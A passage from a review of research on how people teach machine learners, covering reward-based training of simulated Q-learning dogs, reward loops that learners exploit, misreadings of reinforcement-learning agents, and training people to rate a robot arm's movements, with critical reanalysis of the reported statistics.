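Moorman and colleagues then compared these people's scores on soil mixing with those of people in the second experiment who had watched a video of the expert mixing soil. People who did the soil task first scored far worse than the video group. Those who had already done other tasks scored the same as the video group, to within a margin of 10%. A few rounds of practice and correction on other tasks apparently worked as well as seeing the solution.

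This is better evidence of transfer than the arrow experiments, since packing a box and mixing soil have little in common except the principle of dividing up the work. It is weaker in other ways. Everyone saw the videos, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of practice. The score came from a rubric for how usefully people divided the task, not from the robot's performance. Participants also never saw the robot carry out what they had taught, which Moorman and colleagues suspect reduced their motivation to improve.

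In *Teaching the Teacher* (2026), a later study from the same group, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues make the robot's behavior visible by combining augmented reality with live comments from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. They compare this combination with each kind of feedback alone and with a basic system that lets people replay a learned skill on the real robot.

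## Teaching by reward instead of demonstration

People's demonstrations may fall short of optimal teaching sets because good demonstrations are hard to choose, or because people misjudge how the program learns. Teaching by reward helps separate these explanations because the teacher gives no demonstrations. The learner acts, the teacher scores each action with a reward or a punishment, and the learner changes its behavior to collect more reward. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, had people train a cartoon dog this way and compared their teaching with a computed teacher's.

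### How the dog learns

Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. The program stores a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, which estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action. When it has taken a in s, received the score r and ended up in state s′, it updates the number:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · the highest Q available in s′).

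The learning rate α sets how far new experience replaces the old estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much later scores count. With γ = 0, only the score just received counts, and with γ = 0.9, the scores expected from the next step onward count almost as much.

A learner with a high γ can react to a score in ways the teacher doesn't expect. Suppose α is 0.9 and the teacher has once given the full reward of 1 for entering the house from the tile beside the door, which gives that step a value of 0.9. The teacher wants the dog to walk away from the house when it is one tile farther out, and so punishes a step toward the house from there with −0.5. If γ = 0, the value of that step falls from 0 to −0.45, as intended. If γ = 0.9, it rises to 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.28. The dog now values the step more than before, because it leads to a tile from which the dog expects a reward.

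### Four tiles and a door

The dog moved along a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. It started on the tile beside the door and returned there whenever it entered the house. The teacher had to get the dog to plan to go right from every tile.

The obvious approach of rewarding the dog for going home fails because the dog runs through the door again and again and rarely sees the other three tiles. A good teacher has to drive it away from the door first. Chuang and colleagues' computed teacher moved the dog to the far left with as little reward and punishment as possible, so that the lesson would be easy to undo, and then taught it to go right on each tile. This always worked and took 11 steps on average. The dog moved at random 10% of the time, and participants were told it was chasing a squirrel.

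The figure of 11 is an approximation found by a deep learning program that searches for a good teaching strategy, and a simple rule seems to beat it. The teacher punishes every step slightly harder than the last, which makes the dog prefer the direction it didn't just take. After a step left, the dog plans to go right on the tile it came from, and after a step right, it will probably go left the next time it stands there. Once it makes a move on the leftmost tile, the teacher makes it prefer right there too, which ends the lesson. This takes about 8.7 steps on average (own calculation), so people were even further from the best possible teaching than the comparison with 11 suggests.

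### How well people trained the dog

Chuang and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2020. They recruited 791 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 42 because of technical errors, unfinished sessions or almost no feedback. Each of the remaining 749 trained three dogs for up to 40 steps each, scoring every step on a slider from −1 to 1. A "brain scanner" on the screen showed the dog's current preferences and plans.

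Each person got one type of dog. Four types were Q-learners with discount factors of 0, 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9. Two others were versions of an action-signaling learner, which takes a reward or punishment as a sign that the action was right or wrong and ignores what the action leads to.

As they moved the slider, half of the people also saw on the scanner what each possible score would do to the dog. The 2021 paper covers 305 people who had this preview. Their group sizes match those of five groups in the 2020 version, and the success rates fit the same counts exactly, so the two versions describe the same people. The 2020 analysis removed every successful run shorter than 11 steps, but the 2021 analysis apparently kept them all.

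| Learner | Success, all runs | Success, short runs removed | Steps when successful, all runs | Steps when successful, short runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56.1% | 51.3% | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51.5% | 47.1% | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42.1% | 36.9% | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28.4% | 21.9% | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Action-signaling | 35.4% | 30.1% | 17.6 | 20.6 |
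| Computed teacher | 100% | | 11 | |

Even with the easiest dog, people failed almost half the time, and when they succeeded they took well over 11 steps. Their scores still followed a pattern. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the scores a person had given for the same move on the same tile, no simulated dog learned the task. People had evidently changed their scores as the lesson went on, which good teaching requires.

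### The runs that were too short

The 2020 analysis removed 203 of 2,247 runs (9%) on the grounds that a run shorter than the optimal length reflects luck or a misunderstanding. For example, a person who punishes every step can finish in four steps if the dog happens to wander left.

This is a poor filter. The computed teacher takes 11 steps on average, so many of its own runs must have been shorter. A teacher who punished each step harder than the last would finish in fewer than 11 steps about 70% of the time, and the filter would remove those runs. It also removes only successes. In the five groups in the table, it removed 77 of the 384 successful runs, which averaged about six steps.

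The filter could bias the comparison between learners because it removed 29% of the successes with the γ = 0.9 dog but only 18% of those with the γ = 0 dog. People succeeded twice as often with the γ = 0 dog as with the γ = 0.9 dog when all runs were included, and 2.3 times as often when the short runs were removed. The ranking of the learners by success rate is the same either way, so the main finding doesn't depend on the filter.

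The step-count results depend on whether runs are excluded. After the exclusions, the γ = 0.9 dog took the most steps of the five, and the 2020 analysis found a borderline difference between learners (p = 0.05). With all runs included, that dog took the fewest steps, and the differences between learners were not significant (p = 0.79).

The evidence on the preview comes only from the filtered data. The preview didn't significantly change how often people succeeded (p = 0.42), but it shortened successful runs by about two steps (p < 0.05). Chuang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that seeing the learner's internal state isn't very important. But everyone in the experiment could see the dog's current preferences, and only the preview varied, so we can't tell how people would do with no view of that state.

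### What people assume about the learner

People taught best when the learner ignored the future. Chuang and colleagues prove that such a learner is no easier to teach in principle. Whatever the learner's settings, a teacher can choose a score after any step that makes the learner rate the action it just took above or below the alternative on that tile. A teacher can therefore do the same things with any of the learners in the same number of steps. The researchers conclude that people taught some learners better than others because of what people assume about the learner, and that people expect a learner to respond only to the latest score.

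The 2020 version adds that people's favorite learner also learns fast, but the experiment doesn't support this, because every Q-learner had the same learning rate of 0.9. The 2021 paper argues that the learning rate makes no difference to teaching. That holds for the action-signaling learner but not for Q-learning. Suppose a dog with γ = 0 gets a score of 1 for a step left and later gets −0.5 for the same step. With a learning rate α of 0.9, the value of the step ends at −0.36 and the dog avoids it. With α = 0.1, the value ends at 0.04 and the dog would still choose the step over an untried alternative. People might well find the slow learner harder to teach.

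The proof also assumes a perfect teacher who can give scores of any size. A learner with a high γ spreads the effect of a badly chosen score to neighboring tiles, so it may be harder to teach for anyone who makes mistakes, even someone who understands how it learns. A wrong idea of the update can't be the whole explanation, because people with the preview could see the effect of each score before giving it. They still had to plan several steps ahead and realize that the dog must first learn the opposite of what they wanted. A mistaken picture of the learner may account for the 28 percentage points between the best and worst Q-learners, but it can't fully account for the 44 points between the best one and the computed teacher.

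Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), found more direct evidence of the mistaken picture. In their game, a dog had to follow a path around a garden into a house. If a teacher praises each correct step, which is a natural way to teach this, a dog that wants as much reward as possible will walk back and forth on the path and never go in, because entering the house ends the rewards. In the first experiment, 39 people scored 24 separate moves, and 36 of them gave scores that would make at least one such loop worthwhile. One loop, along the path and back through the garden, earned the dog 1.2 points on average, even though people punished some of its steps.

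Knox and Stone had already described the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, calling it "positive circuits." They traced it to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment, and found that it arises when the learner discounts future rewards only slightly. Heavy discounting makes the loops less attractive, which may partly explain why people do better with a low γ.

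In Ho and colleagues' last three experiments, with 180 people each, the dogs (or, in one version, a child) learned from the scores as the lesson went on. Some treated praise as a message, while others tried to maximize it. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably went into the house. In simulations, a simple strategy taught every kind of learner. It rewarded only the final step into the house and punished steps into the garden or backward along the path.

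People didn't discover this strategy. They gave no less praise for the intermediate steps to the dogs that exploited that praise (p = 0.86 in the first of the three experiments), and they gave slightly more to some of them. Even after watching a dog pace up and down the path for ten rounds, they didn't revise their idea of how it learned.

The two studies differ on which learner suits people best. Ho and colleagues' participants taught the action-signaling learner far better than the reward-maximizing ones, while Chuang and colleagues' participants did better with the Q-learner that ignored the future. This is probably because the tasks differed. The four-tile task requires the teacher to undo an earlier lesson, which the garden path does not, and an action-signaling learner that has become confident about an action is slow to adjust. Chuang and colleagues also point out that the earlier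 study tested only one configuration of the reward-maximizing learner.

### Reading a learner's behavior

Teachers learn about a learner partly by watching it, and they often misread what they see. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed videos of programs learning by reinforcement, first to nine people in interviews and then to 34 people online, and asked what was happening. In the interviews, people described an agent with goals, memories and deliberate plans. Some thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety.

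*Grounding Insight* (2026) reexamines the 816 statements from the online study for misunderstandings that matter for teaching. Observers often mistook exploration for randomness, or for a sign that the agent wasn't learning at all, and they tended to equate learning with visible success. On the four tiles, the dog has to walk away from the house before it can learn the whole task, so a teacher who judges by success will call it back too early.

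The learner could also correct the teacher. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes robots that correct the teacher's false beliefs by stating what they do and don't know. It cites an earlier study with people in which such statements led to more informative teaching when the robot allowed for the teacher's likely biases.

### Rating a robot arm's movements

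Sun and colleagues tried to train the teacher instead. They taught ten of their 20 participants how to rate the arm's movements as it learned to reach a target point. The ideal ratings come from the same kind of two-level machine-teaching problem as the arrows in the earlier experiments.

The correct rating for a movement in this task is

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²), with both in millimeters.

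Suppose the arm is 30 mm from the target. The correct rating is −9 for staying still and −18 for moving 30 mm, whether straight to the target or the opposite way. This learner adds up future rewards itself, and a good move improves the next rating because the arm is closer. A sensible person would surely rate the move to the target highest, but giving extra credit for heading toward the target counts that future benefit twice. Ho and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they praised each step toward the house.

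Participants could hardly have guessed this formula, so the training mostly helped them discover it. They first saw that equal distances deserve equal ratings, then that direction doesn't matter, then that ratings fall with distance and with the size of the movement. The last stage was a mix of random cases. The trained group saw the ideal rating beside their own, and the untrained group went through the same stages without it. Afterward everyone taught the robot to reach a line, which the training hadn't covered, and then to reach the original point.

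| Change in the trained group | Target point (trained) | Target line (not trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the ratings | −83% (p < 0.001) | −64% (p < 0.001) |
| Error in the robot's path | −89% (p = 0.013) | −70% (p = 0.27) |

The untrained group didn't improve significantly on anything. As with the arrows, the fall in the rating error is also the share of the gap closed. According to the abstract, the robot also learned the new skill 70% better, but that change could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that several paths to a line earn the same total reward, which makes the robot's path an imprecise measure of the teaching there.

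The evidence for better ratings is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹³, but a Wilcoxon test comparing ten people before and after training can't give a p-value below about 0.002. The analysis must have counted each person's eight ratings as independent observations. The improvement on the line is sizable, but it may not show much general skill, because the correct formula is the same as for the point, except that distance is measured to the line.

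In the tests, the program chose the positions and movements at random. These participants therefore had less control over what the learner encountered than even the dog trainers, whose scores influenced where the dog went next.

The robots taught by the ten people with arrow training followed the ideal path more closely than the trained raters' robots for the first 2.8 seconds on the point and the first 0.7 seconds on the line. After that, the raters' reward-taught robots were more accurate. The path errors in the table cover one second of movement.
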